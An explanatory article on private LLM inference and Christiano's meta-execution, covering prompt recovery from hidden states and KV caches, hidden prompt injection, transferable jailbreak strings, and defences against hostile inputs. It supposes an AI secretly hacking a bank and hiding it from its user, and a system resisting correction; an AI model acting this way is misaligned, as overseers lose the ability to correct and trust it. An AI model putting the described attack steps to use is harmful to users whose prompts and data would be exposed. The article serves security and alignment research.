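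The length of a key can reveal information about the mask. In the ReLU table, most masks produce three blocks of rows, such as zeros in rows 0 to 9, ones in rows 10 to 25 and zeros in rows 26 to 31. The masks 0 and 16 produce only two blocks. If keys for two blocks were shorter, a short key would reveal that the mask was 0 or 16, and the server could use the opened number to narrow the hidden number to two candidates. FuseFSS therefore pads all keys for a given function to the same length. In a test of one GELU step, padding raised the computing time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

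Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with Sigma, a 2024 system that also uses function secret sharing on graphics processors. They replaced only Sigma's nonlinear protocols and ran both systems on the same two EPYC 9654 processors and two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell graphics cards, one card per server. The table shows the time for one pass through the model after the keys are ready and the size of the keys that FuseFSS uses up in that pass.

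| Model | Tokens in prompt | Sigma (seconds) | FuseFSS (seconds) | Speedup | FuseFSS keys (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 1.50 | 0.3 |
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 13.7 |
| BERT-large | 128 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 37.1 |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 11.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.33 | 5.12 | 1.24 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.92 | 8.93 | 1.22 | 134.2 |
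| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.48 | 10.62 | 1.17 | 160.0 |

The paper's headline speedup of 1.24 to 1.50 covers the first five models. On the two much larger LLaMA models, the speedup ranged from 1.05 to 1.22, depending on prompt length. The gains come mainly from the nonlinear steps that FuseFSS compiles, which belong to parts of the model that took 56% of Sigma's time on BERT-base. The compiler doesn't handle matrix multiplications or searches for the largest of many hidden numbers, which attention also requires. Those searches still ran about 1.2 times as fast in tests on BERT-base and GPT-2.

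Distance between the servers adds to these times. Ma and colleagues estimate that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one, compared with 1.15 seconds in the test.

The security proof assumes that at most one of the two servers is corrupted and that the corrupted server is semi-honest. A malicious server could change the answer by altering its shares, as in the attacks on training. The proof also assumes a trusted dealer. A dealer who colluded with either server could read the input, as could the helper in the protocol by Wang, Chang and colleagues.

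### Cost compared with ordinary inference

PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that PUMA needed about five minutes to generate each token. FuseFSS takes about nine seconds for a pass through a model of the same size, but that figure, unlike PUMA's, excludes the time spent preparing keys.

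Such mismatches are common. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) compares every pair of 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 on conditions including the security model, the type of language model and the overheads each paper counted. Only one of the 1,891 pairs was directly comparable, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Reported times can differ widely even for the same system. Das and colleagues list 23 seconds for Sigma on a 7-billion-parameter model, while Ma and colleagues measured 11 seconds on different hardware.

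In 2024, Sigma ran a dense model with 13 billion parameters under full cryptographic protection. None of these systems had run a larger dense model with full protection by July 2026, when Das and colleagues finished collecting papers. Two systems ran larger models under easier conditions. One ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters per token, and the other ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of the computation. The largest public models have more than a trillion parameters.

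Das and colleagues also used each system's published measurements to estimate how fast a 70-billion-parameter model would run. Ordinary inference at this size takes tens of milliseconds per token, while a system like Sigma would take about two minutes and the slowest methods would take several hours. Private inference would be roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. These estimates are extrapolated from models about a tenth of the size, but the order of magnitude stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

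The two minutes for the Sigma-like system don't include the time needed to send about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would be 20 minutes over a fast local network. Someone could deliver the keys in advance, but the servers would still have to exchange about 58 gigabytes for each token. That would take more than an hour over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second, however fast the servers' processors were.

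Of the 62 systems, 55 use the weaker security model, which assumes semi-honest parties, and only four protect against malicious ones. Users also can't adopt private inference on their own. Zhou and colleagues point out that every cryptographic method they reviewed requires the model's provider to run the protocol.

### Giving each server some of the words

Cascade is faster than cryptographic protocols because its servers compute on ordinary numbers instead of shares. Each server handles only some of the token positions in a prompt. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) report that the system is up to 100 times as fast as those protocols and needs less than 1/150 of their communication, but lacks their rigorous privacy guarantees.

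Cascade was a response to an attack from the same group. The attack, described in *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), recovered prompts almost perfectly from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. An attacker with a copy of the model can exploit the fact that, in most language models that generate text, the state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

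A server that sees all of a prompt's hidden states can recover the prompt one token at a time with the *vocabulary-matching attack*. Suppose the prompt is "What is currently the most populated city in Spain?", which has 12 tokens, counting the markers at its beginning and end, and the model is Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The server runs each token in the vocabulary through its copy of the model as a one-token prompt and keeps the one whose state matches the first state it saw. It then tries every token in second place, after the one it found, and continues this way to the end. Recovering the whole prompt takes at most 12 × 256,000 trials, or about 3 million.

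Gaps in what a server sees make the attack much harder. If it sees only the states at positions 3, 5 and 10, it has to guess the first three tokens together, because the first state it can check depends on all three. There are 256,000³ combinations, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 500 years. The gap between positions 5 and 10 leaves five unknown tokens and about 10²⁷ combinations. The server can't recover tokens 11 and 12 from these states, since none of the states depends on them, but it could easily guess that a question ends with a question mark.

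Such guessing wouldn't work against a single share, even with unlimited computing power. But in Cascade, the state at position 10 depends on all ten tokens up to that point, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could recover them. Only the size of the search protects the prompt, and an attacker who knows the language may not have to try every combination. If each of the three missing tokens is among the 1,000 most likely, there are only a billion combinations to try, which would take 17 minutes at the same speed.

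Thomas and colleagues also found in tests that Cascade resisted neural networks trained to reconstruct text from hidden states. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

### Why shuffling failed

The earlier fast schemes PermLLM, STIP and Centaur let a server see hidden states after randomly shuffling them or the numbers in them. Their designers argued that there were too many possible orders to try. The vocabulary-matching attack broke all three schemes without trying them all. For example, if the states are out of order, an attacker can compare each candidate token with every state.

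*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flaw in KV-Cloak, which protects a language model's *cache*. The cache holds some of the numbers a server has computed for earlier tokens, so that the server doesn't have to process those tokens again for each new one. The server may move the cache to other machines, whose operators could read it.

KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks, with one row of numbers for each token. It transforms the columns with a secret rotation, adds a marker to one row, shuffles the rows, and mixes them with a second secret transformation. It draws a new shuffle for every block but reuses the other secrets. The rows of a 16-token block can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

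The attacker sends the model a prompt that repeats a single token. All 16 rows are then identical before KV-Cloak adds the marker, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position, and there are 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion. The attacker resends the prompt until it has seen all 16, then subtracts one result from another. This cancels out the repeated token and leaves only the effect of the marker, from which the attacker can work out the reused secrets. Sharing two letters with the same random number creates the same weakness.

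With these secrets, the attacker can undo the protection on other users' blocks and look up each row in a dictionary made from the public model. In tests on graphics processors with 3,000 real prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token but not the order of the tokens within a block, though a language model could often put them in a sensible order. In a separate test with 100 invented cases, they picked the correct password, card number or other sensitive value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time without knowing the token order.

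The attacker needs to read the protected cache and have its own prompts processed with the same secrets as the victim's. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services meet these conditions. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability. Yi and colleagues found that changing the reused row secrets prevents the attacker from applying what it learned to later requests. They recommend replacing the scheme with standard encryption that also detects tampering, which suits this use because nobody has to compute on the cache while it is stored.

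The 21 trillion orders and Cascade's 1.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations both count the steps in one particular attack. A security proof for secret sharing, by contrast, covers every attack within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of. Cascade has withstood the attacks its designers tried, but the shuffling schemes also seemed safe until someone found an attack that didn't require trying every order.

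### What happens to a harmful prompt

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend a fraudulent investment. With two-server inference, neither server can read the instruction. Each server adds and multiplies numbers that look random, and no wording on the page can change those operations. But together the servers compute the model's answer, so if the model would have followed the instruction on one machine, the user receives shares of the same bad recommendation.

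A correct protocol for private inference gives nearly the same answers as ordinary inference. Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS's arithmetic with ordinary inference on 13 tests of language ability, and accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Private inference would be of little use if it changed the model's answers, and it has no way to correct only the bad ones. Rounding might occasionally spoil an attack that depends on very precise numbers, but it could just as easily cause a wrong answer to a harmless input.

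Many systems don't reproduce the original model exactly. Das and colleagues classify 40 of their 62 systems as approximating the model and another 14 as modifying it, often to replace functions that are slow to compute on shares. An altered model may refuse slightly different requests than the original does, so safety tests of the original don't fully cover it.

A company that runs a language model can normally screen prompts for attempts to misuse it and review them after an incident. In private inference, it cannot do either because it sees only random-looking numbers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their work may make abuse harder to monitor. They suggest controlling who can use the service, limiting the number of requests, and checking the model's outputs at points where the system reveals them anyway.

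The first two measures work without reading anything, but they can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Checking the output lets someone besides the user see the answer, which often reveals the question. The servers could instead run a filter on the shares, like the secret spam filter that Prio allows. If the filter were a language model, it would add another slow computation, and a prompt written to mislead one model might also mislead the other.

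When a third party has planted harmful text in a page, the user has no reason to hide it from a filter and can run the filter on their own computer before splitting the page into secret shares. The protection depends on how well the filter recognises attacks, and private inference doesn't add to it.

### Attackers who search for a harmful input

A user may also be the attacker. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) assumes a semi-honest server and a malicious client who wants the model to give a wrong answer. It studies image classifiers that run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on encrypted data. In one example, an attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake him for an administrator.

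The attacker sends a photo and receives the model's score for each possible answer. He then changes the photo slightly. If the scores move in the direction he wants, he keeps the change, and otherwise he tries the opposite one. After a few hundred attempts, the small changes may produce a photo that the system misidentifies. The server cannot see that it is receiving hundreds of nearly identical photos.

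On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 94% of cases, using about 200 queries on average. The better of two earlier attacks succeeded in 74% of cases and used about 300. According to the paper's abstract, the attack reduces the number of queries by a factor of 3 to 8, a much larger reduction than in this comparison.

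Xue and colleagues' defence, RobPI, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the scores before the client can decrypt them. If an attacker's change to the photo lowers a score by 0.05, comparing the noisy scores from before and after will show a rise about 36% of the time, and he will discard a change he should have kept. The noise affects an honest user much less, because the model usually prefers one answer by a wide margin. If the top two scores are 0.5 apart, the noise reverses them only about once in 5,000 queries.

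The researchers also trained the model with noise so that it would tolerate the defence better. On CIFAR-10, this version resisted 92% of attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer and 63% of attacks meant to produce any wrong answer. It classified 74.6% of normal images correctly. Training the model on examples of attacks, a common alternative, stopped 86% of attacks of the first kind, but the model's accuracy was only 67.9%.

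An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same photo several times and averaging the scores. With three copies of each photo, 84% of aimed attacks failed, down from 92%. With five copies, the failure rate returned to 92%, because the attacker was limited to about 300 queries and could try fewer changes. An attacker allowed more queries could presumably do better. Xue and colleagues raised the failure rate for three copies to 91% by using noise with an average of 3 instead of 0. It is unclear why this helped, since a constant offset cancels out when the attacker compares two scores.

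RobPI shows that an operator can make attacks harder without reading the inputs. But it only disrupts searches that depend on the server's scores, so it doesn't stop a harmful input the attacker already has. In systems like FuseFSS, where the weights are public, an attacker can search on their own copy of the model, without noise or a limit on queries. Even when the target's weights are secret, an attacker can sometimes find a working input by searching on other models. Zhou and colleagues describe a method that finds strings of text that make open models comply with forbidden requests. In the original tests, the same strings worked on GPT-3.5 in 87% of cases and on GPT-4 in 47%, although the researchers had no access to either model's weights.

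### Letting a trusted model read everything

Private inference is too slow for the largest models, and some tasks are hard to express as a cryptographic computation. For example, two companies might want to know whether their secret research plans overlap without showing them to each other. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving all the data to a capable model that both sides trust. The model would keep no memory of the task, and strict rules would limit what information could leave it.

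A language model could instead run on a processor that isolates its work from the machine's operator. Zhou and colleagues report that on one recent generation of NVIDIA chips, this isolation slows most language-model queries by less than 7%. Users no longer have to assume that two servers won't collude, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such processors.

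The proposal replaces the imagined trusted party that cryptographers use to define security with a real model. Nobody can corrupt the imagined party, but the model reads both companies' research plans, including any instruction that one company hides in its own. If the instruction makes the model answer "yes" only when the other company's plan mentions a certain chemical, the answer reveals whether the plan mentions it while looking like an ordinary result.

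## Christiano's meta-execution: dividing a hostile input by meaning

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a way to process a text that might contain a hidden instruction without anyone reading the whole text. Many copies of an agent would work on it, and each would see only a small piece or a short description of one. Unlike secret shares, which look like random numbers, these pieces must be meaningful enough for the copies to do useful work, but too simple to do harm.

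Christiano designed meta-execution for *iterated amplification*, his plan for training capable AI systems that stay helpful. Training starts with an *overseer*, usually a person, who answers questions. The overseer answers harder questions by giving parts of them to many assistants, and a machine-learning model then learns to produce the group's answers quickly by itself. Copies of this model become the assistants in the next round. A model that learns from people inherits their weaknesses, so an argument that would mislead the overseer may mislead the model too. Christiano hoped that each round would remove some of these weaknesses. He expected to need other methods for weaknesses that the training introduces.

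### Random failures and attacks

*Reliability amplification* means combining agents that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. If three copies of an agent each independently give a wrong answer 1% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Dividing work without such a check makes failure more likely. If an answer depends on ten copies and any one of them can spoil it, the group fails almost 10% of the time.

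*Security amplification* concerns inputs that make an agent fail consistently, which Christiano calls attacks. Adding copies doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy persuades them all. Voting can even help an attacker. If a message misleads each copy 60% of the time, it misleads a majority of three copies 65% of the time.

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an attack. The proportion of inputs that are attacks matters less, because one harmful message among a trillion harmless ones is still dangerous if someone knows how to write it. Security amplification should produce a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. It should also work against attackers smarter than the members, so it can't depend on the members recognising an attack.

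### How the copies read a sentence

In meta-execution, the copies exchange short messages that can contain references to other messages. A copy sees a label such as [x] in place of each reference. It can open the reference, ask another copy a question, or send back an answer. Its questions can include labels, so it can pass on material it hasn't read. Each copy has a limited budget of operations and must give part of it to any copy it consults.

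For example, a copy might receive the question "What does the sentence with the list of words [s] mean?", where [s] refers to the words of "Ann is not playing solitaire." The copy asks other copies about single words and how the parts fit together, without opening the list itself. The group represents the meaning as a chain of messages.

| Message | What a copy learns from this message alone |
|---|---|
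| [x] has the property [y] | The sentence describes someone or something |
| does not have the property [z] | The sentence denies something |
| is currently doing [w] | The property is an activity |
| playing the game [v] | The activity is a game |
| solitaire | The name of a game |

The group can use this chain to answer questions. If someone asks whether Ann is playing patience, the British name for solitaire, one copy compares the two games and reports that they are the same. Another copy sees that the sentence denies that she is playing [v] and answers no, though neither copy has read the sentence itself.

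### A magic phrase

In the simplest of the three kinds of attack Christiano considered, an agent fails whenever it sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Showing the agent the phrase one letter at a time wouldn't be safe, because after "not playing so" it might guess the rest and fail. In meta-execution, one copy of the agent sees the denial and another sees the name of the game, so neither has a reason to think of the whole phrase.

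The phrase could still reappear later, for example if a copy summarises the sentence. The copies can't avoid it on purpose, because they don't know which phrase is dangerous. Christiano suggested that they make some of their choices at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write. The attacker then has to make the copies likely to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably much harder than writing it in a message.

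If the phrase still occasionally appears by chance, reliability amplification can deal with these rare failures. This works only for unusual phrases. An agent that failed whenever it read "one more" would fail constantly in ordinary work, and Christiano considered such an agent too weak to start with.

Reading a long message one word at a time would be very slow, so Christiano proposed repeating the procedure at several levels. One group divides a thousand-word message into sentences, and each member that receives a sentence is itself a group that divides it into words.

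### An unreasonably compelling argument

An argument written by something much smarter than a person might persuade people of almost anything. Hiding individual words doesn't help, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound.

Christiano's idea was to judge a proposed proof more abstractly. A copy would ask how to decide whether "conclusion [x]" follows from "premises [a] and [b]", instead of reading the proof and consulting its intuition. It would then check a description of the reasoning, such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". An argument that persuades people only through rhetoric should lose its force when they see how it persuaded them.

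An attacker could try to write an argument that remains convincing at every level of description. If such an argument exists, adding rounds can't make the system harder to attack than it is to find that argument. Christiano couldn't think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack. But a false argument can survive scrutiny if everyone who checks it shares a mistaken belief. Christiano also thought it more likely that this defence would fail because copies would be unable to evaluate arguments without reading them.

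### A broken intuition

Some judgements can't be divided at all. A person may answer a question within twenty seconds without knowing how they reached the answer. Most such answers may be right, but some could be badly wrong. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that upsets someone so much that they respond irrationally. An attacker could arrange for an important decision to depend on this kind of question.

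The group can't examine the intuition itself, but it can change the argument around it. For instance, it could ask the same question about a similar case with less upsetting details and see whether the answer changes. Christiano doubted there would be good reason to call an answer a vulnerability if it passed every such test. As with compelling arguments, his defence depends on a judgement about which errors count as attacks.

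He described his treatment of all three cases as informal and said he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would solve them. He later added a note to the proposal saying the basic approach still seemed plausible, but it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

### When a piece is simpler than the whole

In 2018 Christiano set out a more mathematical argument for why dividing questions might make attacks harder to find. It needs a measure of complexity under which the pieces of a question are simpler than the question itself. He imagined asking a sensible person to pick a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person picks question Q, its complexity is

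k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

This k is unrelated to the number of shares in Shamir's scheme. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits.

Suppose the simplest attack on one copy has a complexity of 40 bits. If the group can split a 45-bit question into pieces that are all below 40 bits, every copy that reads a piece is safe. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy. A group of such groups should be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds of grouping, an attack might be too complex for anyone to find.

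To show that pieces can be simpler, Christiano assumed that half the time the person picks a random question, then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion is therefore more likely to be picked if it could come from many different questions. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?"

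If every question has N subquestions, a subquestion's probability is at least 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. The factor of 2 is there because the person uses this method only half the time. A subquestion is therefore simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that total.

With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion must discard roughly 5 bits of information about the original question. The table shows what this guarantees if all the questions that lead to a subquestion are equally likely.

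| Questions leading to the subquestion | Minimum probability compared with the original question | Guaranteed complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8/32, or a quarter | at most 2 bits higher |
| 32 | 32/32, or the same | no higher |
| 64 | 64/32, or double | at least 1 bit lower |

An attacker would therefore want to write a message whose pieces could have come from few other messages. For example, if a subquestion has to repeat a strange phrase from the message, it may not discard enough information to be simpler.

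Christiano wrote of his formula, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He expected a better definition to depend on how questions and subquestions are connected, so that no small set of questions keeps leading back to itself. The argument also requires a group to behave well whenever all its members do, which he treated as a separate open problem.

### Searching for attacks in advance

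The argument also requires that the simplest questions are safe to read. Christiano suggested testing this by searching for attacks on a careful, well-briefed person. A tester who tries a new question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can try about 200,000 a year, so ten testers can try 2 million. He suspected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so it seemed feasible to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack.

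Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contained no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between the two attacks would start to appear. These figures correspond to about 27 and 100 bits of complexity.

A search that found no attacks would leave some doubt even at the lower figure. If one specific attack comes up on average once in 10⁸ random picks, a search of 10⁸ picks has a 37% chance of missing it. The testers also have to notice when an attack has worked, which may be difficult if it changes someone's judgement only slightly.

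### An overseer who reads only a few words

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work might have in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can read as much of the material as time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only messages from a set small enough to check for attacks in advance. The limit also applies to answers from other copies, so a corrupted copy can't send another copy a message outside that set.

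Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into amounts of text and image.

| Type of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Typical English allows more words because each word makes some of the next ones more likely. But a limit of ten words for 10⁸ inputs implies only about six equally likely choices per word, which seems low, so the real limit may be lower than ten words.

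A low-bandwidth overseer has so few possible inputs that someone could record its answer to every permitted message in a lookup table and use copies of the table instead. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

Iterated amplification with a high-bandwidth overseer can learn from someone who uses common sense on a whole problem. If the overseer is low-bandwidth, people first have to work out how to reason in small explicit steps, including about philosophical questions they don't yet know how to answer. Saunders became more nervous about the plan after recognising this, but he still hoped further work would clarify whether it could succeed.

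Christiano thought that even recognising an image might be possible this way. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about a picture in front of a judge who couldn't see it. One debater might claim that the picture showed a cat because it had pointy ears, then support this by saying that two lines at the edge of the left ear met at 60 degrees. The claims became simpler until the debaters disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at.

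Christiano believed that an honest debater could win this game quite easily, and that groups of copies could therefore classify images. Three informal rounds are weak evidence for this. The debaters could also see the whole picture, so they knew which details to mention, whereas a group in which nobody can see the picture has to find those details by asking questions.

### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

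Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano, argued that dividing a task can make the knowledge needed to do it unusable. A fluent translator learns from many whole sentences and often can't explain why one translation sounds right. The translator can use this knowledge only when shown a whole sentence, so copies that each see only a word or two can't use it, even though they all have it.

Christiano accepted that the group would lose some abilities. After enough rounds, its members might not know French and be able only to suggest consulting an English-to-French dictionary. He argued this was acceptable as long as the group remained *universal*, meaning that enough copies could eventually work out how to do almost anything, including learn from dictionaries and human experts.

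Dai asked how such a group could match the best machine translators, which learn from pairs of sentences. He could only think of having the copies carry out a translation program's calculations by hand. Each copy would then act as a "human transistor", and its knowledge of what words mean would make no difference.

Christiano replied that the copies could translate differently from the program, by working out the meaning of the original and then expressing it in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, they could ask whether it was an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how other writers had used it. A person could do useful work on grammatical phrases of up to ten words. He had often challenged people to name a task that he couldn't divide, and found it very hard to get stuck.

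Dai then asked Christiano to divide a sentence saying that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" were unable to sit still for longer than a few seconds. His procedure tries every way of cutting the sentence in two, including after "class". Some copies list possible meanings of the first part, others list possible meanings of the second, and others judge how plausible each combination is.

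This finds the literal meaning, that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Dai had chosen the sentence for its subtle ambiguity, since it can also suggest that undisciplined children in general tend to be restless. Christiano thought the copies might find this second meaning only after searching a very large collection of texts, or by testing other meanings close to the literal one. He also said that working through all the divisions would take exponentially long. The example shows that the method can divide a sentence, but leaves open whether it would find the meanings a fluent reader sees immediately.

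Mistakes are also hard to correct. If linguists are wrong about a rule, every copy that relies on it will make the same error, and random choices won't fix it. A neural network can adjust itself when someone points out a bad translation, but a group has to work out which of its many small judgements was wrong. Christiano also agreed that iterated amplification has a general limitation here. To translate this way, an AI system first has to learn to apply linguistics, which may be harder than learning to translate directly.

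### Trying to help with only part of the picture

Dai's most serious version of the objection concerns *corrigibility*. Christiano uses the word for agents that are honest, volunteer useful information, and help people notice and correct mistakes. Dai suspected that people's sense of how to be helpful might be as hard to put into words as their sense of a good translation. Copies that see only fragments might interpret requests too literally and miss what the user wanted.

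The group could try to learn helpfulness from outside experts, but it would face the original problem again, because a long passage might corrupt an expert, and an expert shown only fragments can't use everything they know. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano distinguished misunderstanding a user from working against them. Suppose a user asks an AI system to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank without realising that the user would object. He called this a failure of competence, which a reasonably capable system should be able to avoid. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to stop it. He thought avoiding incorrigible behaviour would require less knowledge of the user. His distinction makes the problem smaller, but the copies still have to understand a task well enough to recognise a serious mistake.

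### When helpful members form a harmful group

In a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether a group of helpful copies would be helpful as a whole. He compared the group to the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. The person's taste in food doesn't affect what the room orders from a restaurant, because they don't know they're ordering. Similarly, good people who carry out small steps of a plan can't keep it harmless if none of them understands the plan.

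Yudkowsky gave the example of inventing a method for training neural networks that requires advanced calculus. Each member of the group starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops working. He couldn't see how they would invent the method unless they were blindly running some larger program. That program might have its own aims, and the members wouldn't know enough to notice.

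Christiano agreed that combining helpful agents doesn't guarantee a helpful system. In his view, a system becomes harmful when something in it searches for ways to achieve a harmful aim. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of search, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat the process. He agreed that if helpful agents carried out a harmful search anyway, "we're back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it with experiments.

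Christiano's 2018 argument includes an example of how a harmful search can arise. One copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but together they lead the system to pursue a description that may be wrong, and it may resist correction because that would interfere with the pursuit. Christiano later suggested asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which allows for checking with the user.

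Smaller pieces make it harder for a hostile message to influence a copy, but they also make it harder for the copy to see what its work is for.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Christiano pointed out that researchers could test many of his claims without AI, by having people play the copies. He had tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him more optimistic about the idea, though he was still unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

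*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a more systematic test of divided reasoning, run by the research organisation Ought. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and backed these with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

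Ought analysed 2,722 judgements, with 49 complete arguments at the greatest depth. The table shows each version's results with its best settings, which were chosen to keep the number of accepted false claims low.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
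| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could therefore distinguish some good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole, but they rejected more than half of the true claims. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the results, which makes the results look better than they would in a fresh test. With three other settings for the divided arguments, between 55% and 67% of judgments were correct. The experiment didn't show that dividing an argument into subclaims worked better than giving one judge the claim with a few quotes.

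Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so the best setting for divided arguments relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. With a more lenient setting, nine of the 25 false claims passed. In eight of these, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. It sounded plausible because the supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were adults, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but this evidence was spread over several passages and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. A reader of the whole review would have had little trouble seeing that the claim was false. Dai predicted this kind of loss, and it occurred here in a task much simpler than the ones Christiano had in mind.

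The judges faced a mild form of attack because the experts chose quotes to support false claims. But nobody tried to manipulate the judges into abandoning their task, so the experiment tested whether people can reason in pieces but did not show whether doing so protects them from manipulation.

### A million steps without an error

Language models have since made it possible to divide work much more finely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

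The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

If the model makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves, a single attempt at the whole puzzle will contain about 1,000 errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gains a lead of three votes is roughly (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of any error is about 0.1%. Requiring a lead of only two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one error. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

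The errors weren't completely independent. The model erred much more often on some positions than others, for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this correlation by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. When they kept such answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain.

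This is strong evidence for reliability amplification on a task with a known method. It provides little evidence about security amplification, because nobody was trying to make the system fail. An attacker who could choose the positions would look for one where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, and extra votes would then make that answer more likely to win. The system also gave every call the whole input, all 20 disks, so a position that misled the model would have misled every voter.

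The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into moves, whereas a group using meta-execution has to work out how to divide a question. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which agents divided the problem, and reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They suggest that giving each agent a narrow view of a task could make AI systems easier to control and make it harder for agents to collude, though the puzzle experiment didn't test either suggestion.

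### What became of the proposal

Ought moved from having groups produce answers to having them evaluate answers, as in the film-review experiment. In a later online discussion, one participant worried that this would create a new security problem. If a model is trained to earn good evaluations, the training may select for answers that exploit the judges' weaknesses, even without an outside attacker.

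Another participant thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to keep up with other ways of building AI, and preferred to filter out dangerous inputs. The first participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them.

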